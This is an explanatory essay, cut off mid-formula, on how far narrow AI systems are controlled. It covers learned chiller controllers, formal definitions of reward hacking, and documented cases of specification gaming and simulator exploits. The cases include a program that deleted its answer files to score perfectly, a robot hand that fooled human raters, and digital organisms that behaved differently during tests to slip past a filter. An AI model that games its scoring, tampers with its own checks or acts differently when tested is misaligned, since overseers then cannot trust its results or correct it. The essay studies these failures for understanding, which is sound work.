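# Are narrow AI systems effectively controlled by programming, restricted environments and oversight?

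## What it means to say that narrow AI is under control

A narrow artificial intelligence (AI) system does one task or a small set of tasks, such as playing Go, setting prices or driving a car. A general-purpose system, such as a large language model with tools, can attempt many unrelated tasks. The difference is one of degree. Contributors to LessWrong, an online forum, point out that a language model is fairly general, because text is such a large domain, but less general than a person.

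Writers on the risks of advanced AI tend to treat narrow systems as easier to control. One example is Wikipedia's article on the AI control problem, which is the problem of building a machine far more intelligent than people that helps its makers and does not harm them. The version a blog reposted in November 2020 as *ai control problem* (2020) said that the weak (an older word for narrow) AI systems of the day "can be monitored and easily shut down and modified if they misbehave".

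That sentence is the first half of a contrast with a superintelligence that foresees the shutdown and outwits the people attempting it. The contrast suggests that weak systems stay manageable mainly because they are weak. Further down, the editors wrote that weak systems had occasionally caused harm, some of it catastrophic, even after testing. The two statements are compatible, because a machine that anyone can switch off can still hurt someone before it is switched off.

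Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, believes that people cannot fully control advanced AI, but he too has called some narrow systems easy to control. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) divides narrow systems into static ones and ones that can learn. Its example of a static system is a program that plays tic-tac-toe. A programmer can verify the program from its source code, and Yampolskiy considers it "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe". That seems right, because nine squares with three possible states each give at most 19,683 boards, and a checker can go through all of them. The paper leaves the other easy cases, and those of average difficulty, to future work and focuses on superintelligence.

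Six years earlier, Yampolskiy had been less reassuring about narrow systems. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) compiles a timeline of AI failures and generalises from it: "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X." (The second author's name appears to be a joke about Microsoft's spelling checker.) The paper concedes that this may look trivial, but defends it as a way to predict failures, such as software for generating jokes sometimes not being funny.

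The generalisation is weaker than it sounds. Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ each time someone uses it, independently of the other times. The chance of at least one failure in $n$ uses is

$$1-(1-p)^n,$$

which approaches 1 as $n$ grows, for any $p$ above zero. A device that fails one time in ten has about a 65% chance of failing at least once in ten uses. A device that fails one time in a million has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in a million uses. The generalisation covers both devices, so it can't help anyone decide which one to install. Nor does it give any idea of how bad the failure will be, though Yampolskiy and Spellchecker did judge the failures of narrow systems to be moderate, about as serious as failures in cybersecurity. And the tic-tac-toe program looks like an exception to it: leaving aside broken hardware, its $p$ is zero.

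### A thermostat and a chiller plant

Most narrow systems lie somewhere between a tic-tac-toe program and the systems that Yampolskiy worries about. Looking at the parts of such a system separately helps show what "control" could mean, and a thermostat has all of these parts in simple form.

Say the thermostat turns the cooling on when a room passes 24 °C and off when it drops below 22 °C. That rule is its *policy*, the rule by which a system chooses its next action from what it observes. Its *action space*, the set of actions it can take, consists of turning the cooling on and turning it off. Its *environment* is everything it can observe and act on, here the air of one room. The engineer had a goal, a comfortable room at a tolerable bill, and turned it into a rule in advance, so the thermostat contains only the rule and not the goal. Anyone who reads the rule can work out what the thermostat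 will do at any temperature.

Large buildings have chiller plants, which cool water and pump it round the building. Most plants run on a hand-written program, a much longer version of the thermostat's rule, that determines when each machine starts and what target value, or setpoint, it should hold. Good rules are hard to write because the setpoints can be combined in an enormous number of ways, and the best combination changes with the weather, the number of people inside and the age of the equipment. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial of a learned controller instead, at two working sites. The team came from DeepMind, Google and Trane, which provides building-management systems, and compared the controller with Trane's hand-written rules.

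Every five minutes the learned controller receives 50 measurements, such as temperatures and flow rates, and sends back 12 values, which are setpoints and on/off commands. Nobody wrote the rule that connects the 50 numbers to the 12. The engineers wrote an *objective* instead, a score for the system to raise, and let the policy come out of the data. This is reinforcement learning, and the score at each step is the reward. Here the reward $r_t$ is the energy that the plant used in those five minutes, with a minus sign in front. In full, the problem is to find the policy $\pi$ that achieves

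$$\max_{\pi}\; E_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t} r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad x\le a_t\le y \quad\text{and}\quad c_s(s_t,\dots,s_{T_c})\le u.$$

The sum is the total reward over a stretch of time, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The first constraint keeps each action $a_t$ between fixed limits. The second keeps some function of later sensor readings, such as the highest water temperature over the coming period, below a limit $u$.

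At each step the program samples 100,000 actions that respect the first constraint. A group of neural networks, trained on the plant's own records, predicts how much energy the plant would use after each action and what values 24 quantities with set limits would reach. The networks start from different random weights, so their predictions differ somewhat, and the program uses the spread as a measure of uncertainty. It discards an action if a predicted value plus a margin for that uncertainty exceeds the limit. It usually takes the remaining action with the lowest energy score, and occasionally a more exploratory one to gather data. Each night's data helps train the next day's networks.

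The thermostat and the learned controller differ in where the policy comes from, whereas Yampolskiy's division between static and learning systems concerns whether the policy keeps changing. A system can be both learned and static, because engineers can train a network, freeze it and ship it. Its policy then stays the same, but nobody can read it the way one reads "above 24 °C, turn on". The controller that Luo and colleagues built is learned, changes daily and explores partly at random, which makes it very different from a tic-tac-toe program.

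The energy score is also a *proxy objective*, a measurable stand-in for the *true objective*. The building's owner wants comfortable people, undamaged machines and a lower bill, but energy use reflects only the bill. The rest depends on constraints, as *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows with a simulated cooling plant and a series of tasks of increasing difficulty. In the easiest task, the program sets the number of chillers and nothing limits the temperature, so the optimal policy is to run none. When the program sets the chiller temperature instead, the optimal policy is to choose the highest temperature available.

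Engineers can also build the priorities into the reward. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) describes a program for the chillers at an Australian university. The program receives a large penalty until it has met the hard constraints in the order experts chose, and power consumption comes last.

### Four things "controlled" can mean

Someone who calls such a system controlled might be making any of these claims:

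- It brings about the outcome that its designers intended.
- It stays within set bounds.
- People notice its errors and correct them.
- The harm it can do is limited, whatever it does.

Luo and colleagues report that the learned controller satisfied the constraints and cut energy use by about 9% at a university and 13% at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

Bounds are more complicated, because the program can guarantee only one of the two constraints in the formula. It can keep actions within their limits by never sending a setpoint outside the permitted range. It can't guarantee that sensor readings stay within theirs, because the readings also depend on the weather, the occupants and the machinery. Luo and colleagues found such a guarantee impossible and settled for one that holds if the prediction model is correct. The engineers made manual adjustments when needed,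 and small violations were tolerable in these buildings. A separate set of safety checks in the building-management system could also alter an action before it reached the equipment.

An earlier system in Google's data centres illustrates correction better. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) lists eight safety mechanisms, including continuous monitoring, an automatic retreat to a neutral state after a violation, hand-written rules as a backup, and a human override that takes precedence over any action by the AI. The operators could leave AI mode whenever they liked, but they could not foresee everything the system would do. One was amazed to see it use winter weather to produce colder water than usual, which saved energy. Nothing went wrong, and the system was not out of control in any of the four senses. A system can therefore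 be controlled without being fully predictable, although the tic-tac-toe program is both.

How much harm a narrow AI system can do depends mostly on what it is connected to. Gamble and Gao's team restricted their system to a narrower operating range than it could have used, even though this reduced the savings.

A system can meet some of the four claims and fail others. If the zero-chiller policy ran the real building with the shops and the clinic, it would fail on outcome, because the building would get hot. It would pass on bounds, provided that zero is a permitted number of chillers, and someone may well have permitted it for cold days. Correction would depend on what the operators monitor. If they watched room temperatures, they would catch the fault within hours, but if they watched only the energy meter, they would mistake the fault for excellent performance. The harm would also vary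 within the building, from irritated shoppers to possibly something worse in the clinic.

Obedience to commands guarantees none of the four. In *On Controllability of AI*, a preprint of the 2022 paper, Yampolskiy (2020) imagines a passenger who asks a self-driving car to stop. Under what he terms explicit control, the car obeys at once and stops in the middle of the highway, putting the passenger in danger. He thinks Siri and other narrow systems obey people in this nearly literal way today.

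Writers on superintelligence, including Yampolskiy, usually distinguish capability control (restricted environments, off switches, tripwires) from motivational control (designing the system so that it does not aim at harm). Bounds, correction and limits on harm fall roughly under capability control, and outcomes under motivational control. A writer who cites off switches as proof that narrow AI is under control has not yet shown that it does what people wanted.

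### What each kind of evidence can show

An anecdote can show that a failure is possible, which is enough to refute "this never happens", but it is often poor evidence of why the failure happened. In 2015 a robot killed a worker at a Volkswagen plant in Germany. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's timeline says that a robot for grabbing auto parts "grabbed and killed a man", and they count this as a failure of the intelligence the machine was supposed to have. Wikipedia editors described the same death as possibly due to human error. The case bears on very different claims depending on the cause, which neither one-line account settles.

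A count of AI failures is hard to interpret without knowing how much the systems were used. The 2016 timeline has 16 entries, ten of them from 2015 and 2016, and Yampolskiy and Spellchecker saw an exponential trend in it. But they worked from media reports and kept only the first occurrence of each kind of failure. Over the same decades, the number of AI systems in use grew, and so did press interest in them, so constant or even falling failure rates could produce the same curve. The definition of a failure is also loose. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker concede that, on the most extreme reading, every bug in any program with an "if" statement would qualify. One of their 2016 entries is a Go program that lost a game, although it won the match four games to one and the same paper lists that victory among AI's triumphs. Even a large incident database can't give a failure rate unless someone also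 records how much people use the systems.

Unlike a count of accidents, an accident rate divides failures by miles driven, hours run or decisions made. This allows a comparison with a human driver or a hand-written rule, as long as both worked under similar conditions. A car that drives only on dry roads in daylight should have a lower accident rate than the average motorist, and its software may not be the reason. Rates are also a poor guide to severe, rare events until the system has accumulated a very large number of miles, hours or decisions.

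Controlled experiments deal with the problem of conditions directly. Luo and colleagues alternated the learned controller and the hand-written rules daily, so that both met similar weather and demand. This is strong evidence that the learned controller saved energy at those two sites, but weaker evidence of safety, because trials are short. A controller that commits a serious fault at random once every ten days on average still has about a one-in-twenty chance of getting through a month without one. The results also come from the people who built the system and the company whose rules it beat. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes the trials as two live field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

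The last kind of evidence is the audit, in which outsiders inspect the system, its records or the procedures around it. A good auditor can find a fault before it hurts anyone, which the other methods mostly can't do, and can test a safeguard, for example by feeding in a false sensor reading to see whether the automatic fallback works. A company's description of its own safeguards is no substitute for an audit. Gamble and Gao report savings of around 30% and list their eight mechanisms, but don't say how often the system fell back to the neutral state or an operator stepped in. Outsiders can't even be sure what type of system it was. Luo and colleagues describe their algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres, but the 2026 survey doesn't count the Google system as reinforcement learning, for lack of a public primary source confirming it.

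An audit of a system that keeps learning soon goes out of date. An auditor who examined the chiller controller's networks on Monday would know little for certain about the networks on Tuesday, after they had trained on another day of data. But retraining does not change the fixed limits on the controller's setpoints.

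## Stating the goal: when a system does what it was told and not what was meant

A learned system gets its policy from a program that scores the current policy, tries variations, keeps whatever raises the score, and repeats. In the simulated cooling plant with no temperature limit, this process leads towards switching off every chiller, because the score depends only on energy use.

An evolutionary algorithm produces the variations by keeping a population of candidates, copying the high scorers with random changes and dropping the low scorers. Its users call the score *fitness*. A reinforcement learning program usually adjusts the numbers inside a single neural network so that actions that brought more reward become more likely. Both kinds of program only compare scores, so anything the engineer wanted but left out of the score has no influence on the result.

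In the DeepMind post *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe a robot arm whose task was to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The engineers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, measured while the arm was not touching the block. Stacking the block would have earned the reward, but the arm earned it by flipping the block upside down, which is much easier. "Specification gaming" means scoring well on the proxy objective in a way that defeats the true objective, as the arm did. People who work on reinforcement learning tend to call it "reward hacking".

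To close this loophole, the score would also have to require that the red block be right side up and lined up with the blue one. Nobody mentions either condition when asking a person to stack two blocks. Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification, not the learning algorithm, and point out that someone who only wants to test learning algorithms could count the flip as a good sign. With a correct specification, the same kind of search can produce welcome surprises. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that astonished experts and proved pivotal. The program's score measured winning, which was also what its designers wanted, so it had very few ways to score well without doing what they intended.

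### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they believe is the first formal definition. Write $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ for the expected true return of a policy $\pi$, which is the total true reward it earns on average, and $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ for the same quantity under the proxy. The proxy is *hackable* if the system could adopt two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, with

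$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

In words, switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the score but makes the real result worse. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising the score can never make the real result worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. It can clean or skip each room, which gives eight policies. Suppose the owner values the three rooms equally but the score counts only the attic and the bedroom. This proxy is unhackable, because the kitchen is worth no more to the owner than either room the score counts. If the score counts only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would prefer the two clean rooms.

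A score can also include every room and still go wrong. Suppose it gives one point per room, while the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, with the kitchen worth the most. That score is still safe. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the score fails, because the attic and bedroom together earn two points and the kitchen earns only one, even though the owner values the pair at 2.5 and the kitchen at 3. Roughly, the details an engineer leaves out must not together matter more than any single thing that stays in.

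That already rules out many simple proxies, and more are ruled out if the robot may act at random. The score that counts the attic and the bedroom looked safe, but it is hackable in this case. One robot might clean only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic too. The first robot gets the higher score, 1 against an average of 0.5, but the second is worth more to the owner, an average of 1.5 against 1.

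The same trick works in general. Suppose the proxy and the true objective agree on the best policy and the worst policy, and rescale both so that the worst has value 0 and the best has value 1. Take any other policy, and call its true value $\alpha$ and its proxy value $\beta$. Now consider a system that plays the best policy with probability $\delta$ and the worst one otherwise. Expected returns average out in proportion, so this mixture has value $\delta$ on both scales. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ, choose $\delta$ halfway between them. The mixture then beats the policy on one scale and loses to it on the other, which makes the pair hackable. The only way out is $\alpha=\beta$ for every policy, and then the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does. (A proxy that gives every policy the same score also passes, but it steers nothing.)

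This argument covers systems that can pick a policy at random at the start and stick to it. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for policies that randomise at each step, and show that it still holds if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal by the proxy. But if the system can adopt only finitely many policies, and they don't all behave identically, some useful unhackable proxy always exists, though it may be hard to find.

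The result has mixed implications for narrow systems. A safe proxy is easier to find when a system has few behaviours to choose from. But Skalse and colleagues argue that an engineer can't write a reward for one narrow task and trust that it won't conflict with anything else people care about, because the narrow reward is itself a hackable proxy for those broader values.

A hackable proxy is less worrying than the word "hackable" suggests, because the definition counts any pair of policies, including ones that no search would ever reach. If a dish-washing robot could solve climate change at some cost to the dishes, its proxy would be hackable, but Skalse and colleagues consider that kind of case unlikely to come up. They call their definition arguably too strict and say that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked.

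*Correlated Proxies* (2024) goes further and calls the requirement "clearly too restrictive". Its alternative starts from a reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under that policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states the condition for reward hacking formally:

$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi^*_{\text{proxy}}) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

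where $\pi^*_{\text{proxy}}$ is the policy that scores best on the proxy. In a building, the reference could be the hand-written rules already in use. A learned controller would count as hacking if chasing its score left the building worse off than those rules did. This seems closer to what an owner would want to know, but it requires someone to measure the true return, and that is often the hard part.

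### A boat, some creatures and a repair program

The standard cases date from 1994 to 2016. Researchers still measure specification gaming in general-purpose models, as *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) describes, but the older cases are small enough to analyze completely.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that the company trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The researchers wanted it to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress round it. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect performance in the race closely enough to include the game in an internal benchmark.

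The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players without needing to finish the race. The points presumably worked well enough for human players because most of them assume that the aim of a race is to finish. OpenAI suggests several remedies, such as having the agent imitate human players or having people rate its runs, and thinks that a very small amount of feedback might have prevented the circling. In the post, OpenAI does not report fixing this particular agent.

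The best source for the earlier cases is *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who run evolution inside computers. The people behind the next three cases co-wrote it, so the accounts are close to first-hand, though some were written decades after the event.

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, varying their bodies together with the small neural networks that moved their joints. He wanted creatures that could travel over land, with limbs or by slithering like snakes, and scored each one on its average ground speed over a life of ten simulated seconds. The population evolved into tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some adding a somersault to carry them further. Falling converts a tall body's large potential energy into speed without any need for coordinated legs.

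Anyone watching the simulation can see what is wrong. Sims fixed the scoring by giving each creature time to fall or settle before any movement earned a reward, so a tall body had no stored energy left to exploit.

Peter Krcah, building on that work with a different simulator, wanted creatures that jumped as high as possible. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This mostly worked, producing creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground. But occasionally it produced a tall tower that stood still, which scored well because its centre of gravity was high from the start.

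Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. A motionless tower could no longer score well, since its bottom block never leaves the floor. In the next experiments some creatures were extremely tall, and their jumps scored almost ten times better. The scores didn't reveal a problem, but when Krcah looked at the creatures, he saw a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, and the foot, which had started as the lowest block, swung high into the air.

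The second loophole is easier to see in symbols. Let $z_b(t)$ be the height of block $b$ at time $t$, and let $b_0$ be the block that is lowest at the start. The repaired score was

$$\max_t\; z_{b_0}(t), \qquad\text{whereas a jump is closer to}\qquad \max_t\,\min_b\; z_b(t),$$

the height of whichever block is lowest *at that moment*. The two agree for an animal that stays upright and come apart for one that turns over. The second formula would probably have stopped the pole-vaulters, but the first formula had looked fine as well. Lehman and colleagues end the story with the somersault and mention no second repair.

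GenProg repairs buggy programs. Its user supplies a program and a suite of tests, and GenProg evolves changes to the code, giving more offspring to versions that pass more tests. The user wants a program that works and uses the tests as a proxy for that. People usually write such tests with human programmers in mind, who would not try certain ways of passing them.

MIT Lincoln Labs evaluated GenProg on a faulty sorting program by testing whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list. This version passed because an empty list contains no numbers out of order. A second test, checking that the output holds the same numbers as the input, would have caught the error.

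Another set of experiments compared each program's output with the correct output, which the experimenters had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs with perfect scores appeared all at once. The experimenters read the code and found that these programs were still plainly broken. One of them had deleted the answer files, which was possible because the candidate programs could write to the disk that held them. The scoring function gave full marks when the files were missing, so the other programs in the population got perfect scores without having changed, and the score no longer distinguished a good program from a bad one. Krakovna and colleagues note that engineers commonly assume, wrongly in this case, that a system's actions cannot affect the specification of its own task.

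In a third project, the experimenters limited how much processor time a program could use, to stop runaway computation. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which stayed under the limit because a sleeping program computes nothing.

Lehman and colleagues report that a better scoring method, or a ban on certain kinds of behaviour, eventually solved all three problems, and that GenProg then repaired programs properly. "Eventually" suggests more than one attempt, but they don't say how many.

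### How common it is

Victoria Krakovna, the DeepMind post's first author, keeps a public list of such cases. She started it in April 2018 with 30 examples, mostly from other people's lists, and by April 2020 it had around 60. Anyone can propose a case through an online form. To be included, a behaviour must be a clear hack that satisfies the literal objective but not the designer's intention. A result that is only poor or surprising doesn't qualify.

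The copy of *Specification Gaming Examples* stored in April 2024 has 74 lines, including headings, so the list had grown little since 2020. It gives a short description of each case, the original source and the person who submitted it. The sources vary a lot in quality. Some are peer-reviewed papers, some are videos, and at least one is a tweet by a man who rewarded his robot vacuum cleaner for speed and penalised it for hitting its bumper sensors. He said it learned to drive backwards because there are no bumpers on the back.

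Not every entry clearly meets the criterion. One describes an artificial-life simulation in which a species survived largely by breeding and eating its own young, and it's unclear what objective that violated. Another describes a game-playing agent that made a key reappear, with a note that the game may have been designed that way. The doubtful entries don't matter much if the question is whether specification gaming happens. But the list, like the 2016 timeline of AI failures, doesn't show how often failures happen. Lehman and colleagues' anecdotes don't show this either, because the researchers picked 32 from 90 submissions and call the result a "greatest hits" collection.

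In the preprint *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) tried to measure how often reward hacking occurs, using five learning algorithms and 15 environments, including Atari games, simulated walking bodies and small grid worlds. Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes (complete runs of a task), and the preprint reports reward hacking in 21.3% of them, or about 460.

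That figure needs careful interpretation because the preprint sorts hacking into six categories, some of them very broad. "Objective misalignment", which accounts for 18.7% of the cases, includes a navigation agent that takes an inefficient path, which many people would call mediocre performance rather than hacking. Counting only the category that Shihab and colleagues call specification gaming, 39.8% of the cases, lowers the rate to about 8.5% of the labelled episodes. Adding their "proxy optimization" category, which also fits the usual meaning of reward hacking, raises it to about 15%.

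A panel of experts also decided what the true objectives were. They included energy efficiency for the walking bodies, so running fast but wastefully could perhaps count as reward hacking. Shihab and colleagues built three of the 15 environments to provoke reward hacking. Those three make the overall average hard to apply to anything else, though they can't explain the whole result, since the preprint reports 28.7% for the Atari games and 16.2% for the walking bodies.

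The preprint also has internal problems. In one place it describes the same 2,156 episodes as "non-hacking" and uses them to teach a comparison method what normal behaviour looks like. It also says hacking begins between episodes 200 and 800 of training, but 15,247 episodes spread over 15 environments, five algorithms and ten random seeds would be only about 20 per training run. The team may have kept only a sample of the episodes, but the preprint doesn't explain the discrepancy. A later version exists under another title, and it would be sensible to check whether it still contains the 21.3% figure before quoting it.

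In an earlier experiment, described by Skalse and colleagues, Pan and colleagues (2022) constructed proxy rewards by hand for several environments and tested what happened when an agent optimised them. Reward hacking appeared in five of nine settings, which is good evidence that a flawed proxy often leads to hacking, though not always. It is weak evidence of how often engineers write flawed proxies when they are trying to write good ones. Neither study provides a rate for narrow systems at work in buildings, factories or shops.

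### Are these just bugs?

An engineer might say that these are ordinary software bugs, which people notice and fix. The cases support this view to a fair extent. Sims got creatures that walked, GenProg produced working programs, and none of the repairs required a new theory of learning. The fault was in a few lines of scoring code, and changing those lines removed it.

But somebody had to notice these faults, and the scores didn't reveal them. An ordinary bug tends to make some number worse or crash the program, but specification gaming improves the number people watch most closely. Krcah's figures showed a near-tenfold improvement in jumping, GenProg's files showed perfect marks, and the boat beat human players by 20%. People could see the fault only by looking at the creature's movements, the program's code, or the boat going round in the lagoon. The search also makes the loophole more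 likely to matter. A rare rounding error in ordinary software may go years without affecting anyone, whereas a search that gains from the error will tend to keep whatever triggers it.

Anyone checking a system's behaviour also has to know what a sensible answer would be. In one of Lehman and colleagues' anecdotes, an evolutionary algorithm designed a system of lenses that beat earlier solutions by a factor of two, but one of the lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Someone with no training in optics could reject that design. In another, researchers used evolution to infer the layers of rock underground from the echoes of controlled explosions. The results scored very well on a standard measure in geology, and the researchers were delighted until an expert saw that the results showed chaotic piles of rock that no one with experience of seismic data could accept.

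The timing of inspections also matters. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which the true reward rose with the proxy at first, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. Someone who inspected the system early would have found it working well and might have stopped checking.

One response is to have people rate the system's behaviour and to train it on their ratings. This helps with goals that are easier to recognise than to write down. However, the rating then becomes the proxy for the goal. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand trained this way to grasp an object. It learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the people rating it. More feedback can correct this if someone notices that the hand isn't holding the object.

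Software can detect some of this hacking. Shihab and colleagues report that their automatic detectors caught 81.7% of the hacking episodes experts had identified, and that 78.4% of the alarms were correct. Their detector for specification gaming also needs a measurement of the true objective to compare with the proxy reward. Anyone who has such a measurement could often have included it in the score from the start, unless it is too slow or too expensive to take at every step.

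The "just bugs" reply is therefore strongest for a system that engineers train in a simulator, watch, correct and freeze before anyone uses it. Skalse and colleagues similarly recommend using a reward function to learn a policy in a safe and controlled setting, then validating the policy before deploying it. The reply is weaker for a system that keeps learning while in use, like the chiller controller that Luo and colleagues tested. That controller's behaviour was a stream of setpoints and commands, with no visibly odd movement for anyone to spot.

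## Simulators and test environments: how systems find gaps in them

Advice to train a system in a safe, controlled setting before release assumes that the setting will contain it. There is good reason to expect this, because a system can act only on what its environment offers. A Go program can place stones, and a virtual creature can push against a virtual floor. If the creature misbehaves, the experimenter can delete it.

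A test environment is itself software or hardware, and it usually allows things its designers didn't anticipate. A physics simulator has rounding errors, a chip has stray electromagnetic fields, and a tournament between programs runs on computers with limited memory. A *simulator exploit* is a strategy that works only because of an error in the simulated world or in the program that scores it. The falling towers that Karl Sims evolved were not simulator exploits, because they obeyed his simulated physics and took advantage of a badly chosen score. A simulator exploit can appear even when the score measures the right thing.

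Search is good at finding these errors because it can try states that the designers did not foresee. Suppose one candidate in 100,000 triggers some error. Someone testing the simulator by hand will probably never see it. An evolutionary run with 1,000 candidates in each of 500 generations makes 500,000 trials, and if these were independent draws, the chance of triggering the error at least once would be over 99%.

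The search then keeps the candidates that benefit from an error. If an error doubles a candidate's number of offspring, its descendants can go from one in a thousand to most of the population in little more than ten generations.

### Arithmetic and code

Computers simulate motion in small steps. The simplest way to do this, Euler's method, assumes that speeds and forces stay constant for a short time $h$ and moves everything accordingly. The assumption is slightly wrong, and a weight bouncing on a frictionless spring shows what the error does. The true energy $E$ never changes, but each Euler step gives

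$$E_{\text{next}} = (1+\omega^2h^2)\,E,$$

where $\omega$ is $2\pi$ times the number of bounces per second. With steps of a thousandth of a second, a weight that bounces once a second gains about 4% in energy over that second. A weight that bounces ten times a second ends the same second with about fifty times the energy it started with.

When Sims first tried to evolve swimming creatures, his simulator used a simple Euler method, which Lehman and colleagues report worked well for ordinary movement. But some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the method's accumulated error drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. When he tried to evolve jumping, some creatures knocked the corners of two of their own body parts together, which triggered a fault in the collision code and threw them into the air. After Sims patched the faults, the creatures evolved many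 ways of moving that did obey the physics.

Nick Cheney and his colleagues evolved soft robots built out of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used a rule of thumb that gave robots with more cells shorter time steps. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, which made the steps long. In one long step, the bottom cells could pass into the ground before the simulator detected a collision and pushed them back up. This made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. The rule of thumb was reasonable for a robot of fixed size, but here evolution could change the number of cells and therefore the accuracy of the simulation. The team raised the minimum size, added damping on contact with the ground and changed how the simulator calculated its steps.

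In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software that brakes aircraft as they land on a carrier. The incoming plane hooks a cable, and the software controls the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. No one could find a bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so suspicion turned to the simulator. The winning programs produced a force so large that the number no longer fitted in memory and rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore registered no stress on the plane or the pilot, and the programs received a perfect score.

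A twitching swimmer can't exist outside its simulator, but someone could have installed Feldt's controller on a ship, where the force would have been real. That didn't happen because the result was suspiciously good, and Feldt later proposed using evolution to find bugs in software.

Patching doesn't always work as well as it did for Sims. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for arrangements of carbon atoms with low energy, hoping for something like a new buckyball (a hollow cage of carbon atoms). The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between the atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point, where the model gave a very low energy. The physicists patched the model, but the next search broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. The model may well have been accurate for every arrangement a chemist would consider, but the search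 also tried others.

Systems can exploit ordinary software faults in the same way. Students in a class at the University of Texas at Austin, also in 1997, wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. One student entered an evolved neural network that could choose extremely distant squares, and it won many games by opening with such a move. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. The move was legal, and the network did not need to represent its opponents' memory, because winning was enough for it to be selected.

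A team at the University of Freiburg evolved a program to play Q\*bert, an old Atari game, and it exploited two bugs. In the first, which was already known, the program lured an enemy into jumping off the platform with it and collected the points, but the game failed to deduct a life. In the second, the program finished the first level with a particular sequence of moves, after which the game did not advance. Instead, the platforms blinked and the game kept awarding points, which raised the best known score from around 24,000 to nearly a million. The developers of the original game, who had worked on a different version, had never heard of the second bug, although people had been playing for decades.

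### A circuit that used more than its wiring

One possible response to these cases is to use real equipment instead of a simulator. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit directly on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose internal connections software can rewire. The task was to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one, and after 5,000 generations the circuit did so perfectly.

Thompson then examined how the circuit worked and found that it depended on the temperature of the laboratory and on manufacturing quirks of that particular chip. When he disabled the elements that had no connection to the main circuit, assuming that they did nothing, the circuit performed worse. Lehman and colleagues attributed this to subtle electromagnetic coupling between parts that the wiring diagram showed as separate.

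Evolution selected circuits by how they behaved on the real chip, so the search had no errors in simulated physics to exploit. The diagram was a simplified description of that chip. An engineer who relies on a diagram to show that two components can't influence each other is making an assumption that Thompson's circuit violated. The consequence for this circuit was mostly fragility, because it depended on one chip at one temperature and was of little use anywhere else.

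### A test that differs from real use

Designers often use a restricted environment as a test and release only the systems that pass. This can fail if a system can detect a difference between the test and real use. Charles Ofria ran into this problem with digital organisms, short programs that copy themselves and compete for computer time.

Organisms that performed certain tasks ran faster and so copied themselves faster. Ofria wanted to study how organisms withstand harmful mutations, so he tried to keep copying rates from improving. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment, and eliminated the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then started to rise.

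The test always supplied the same inputs. Some mutants stopped copying when they received those inputs, so they passed the test, and then copied faster than their parents once they were back in the main environment. The filter removed only the organisms that copied faster during the test, so this behaviour could evolve without foresight or any notion of a test.

Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal ones. This helped, but rates kept rising, because some organisms now performed the speed-up tasks only part of the time, at random. An organism that performs such a task with probability $p$ escapes one test with probability $1-p$, and escapes $k$ independent tests with probability

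$$(1-p)^k.$$

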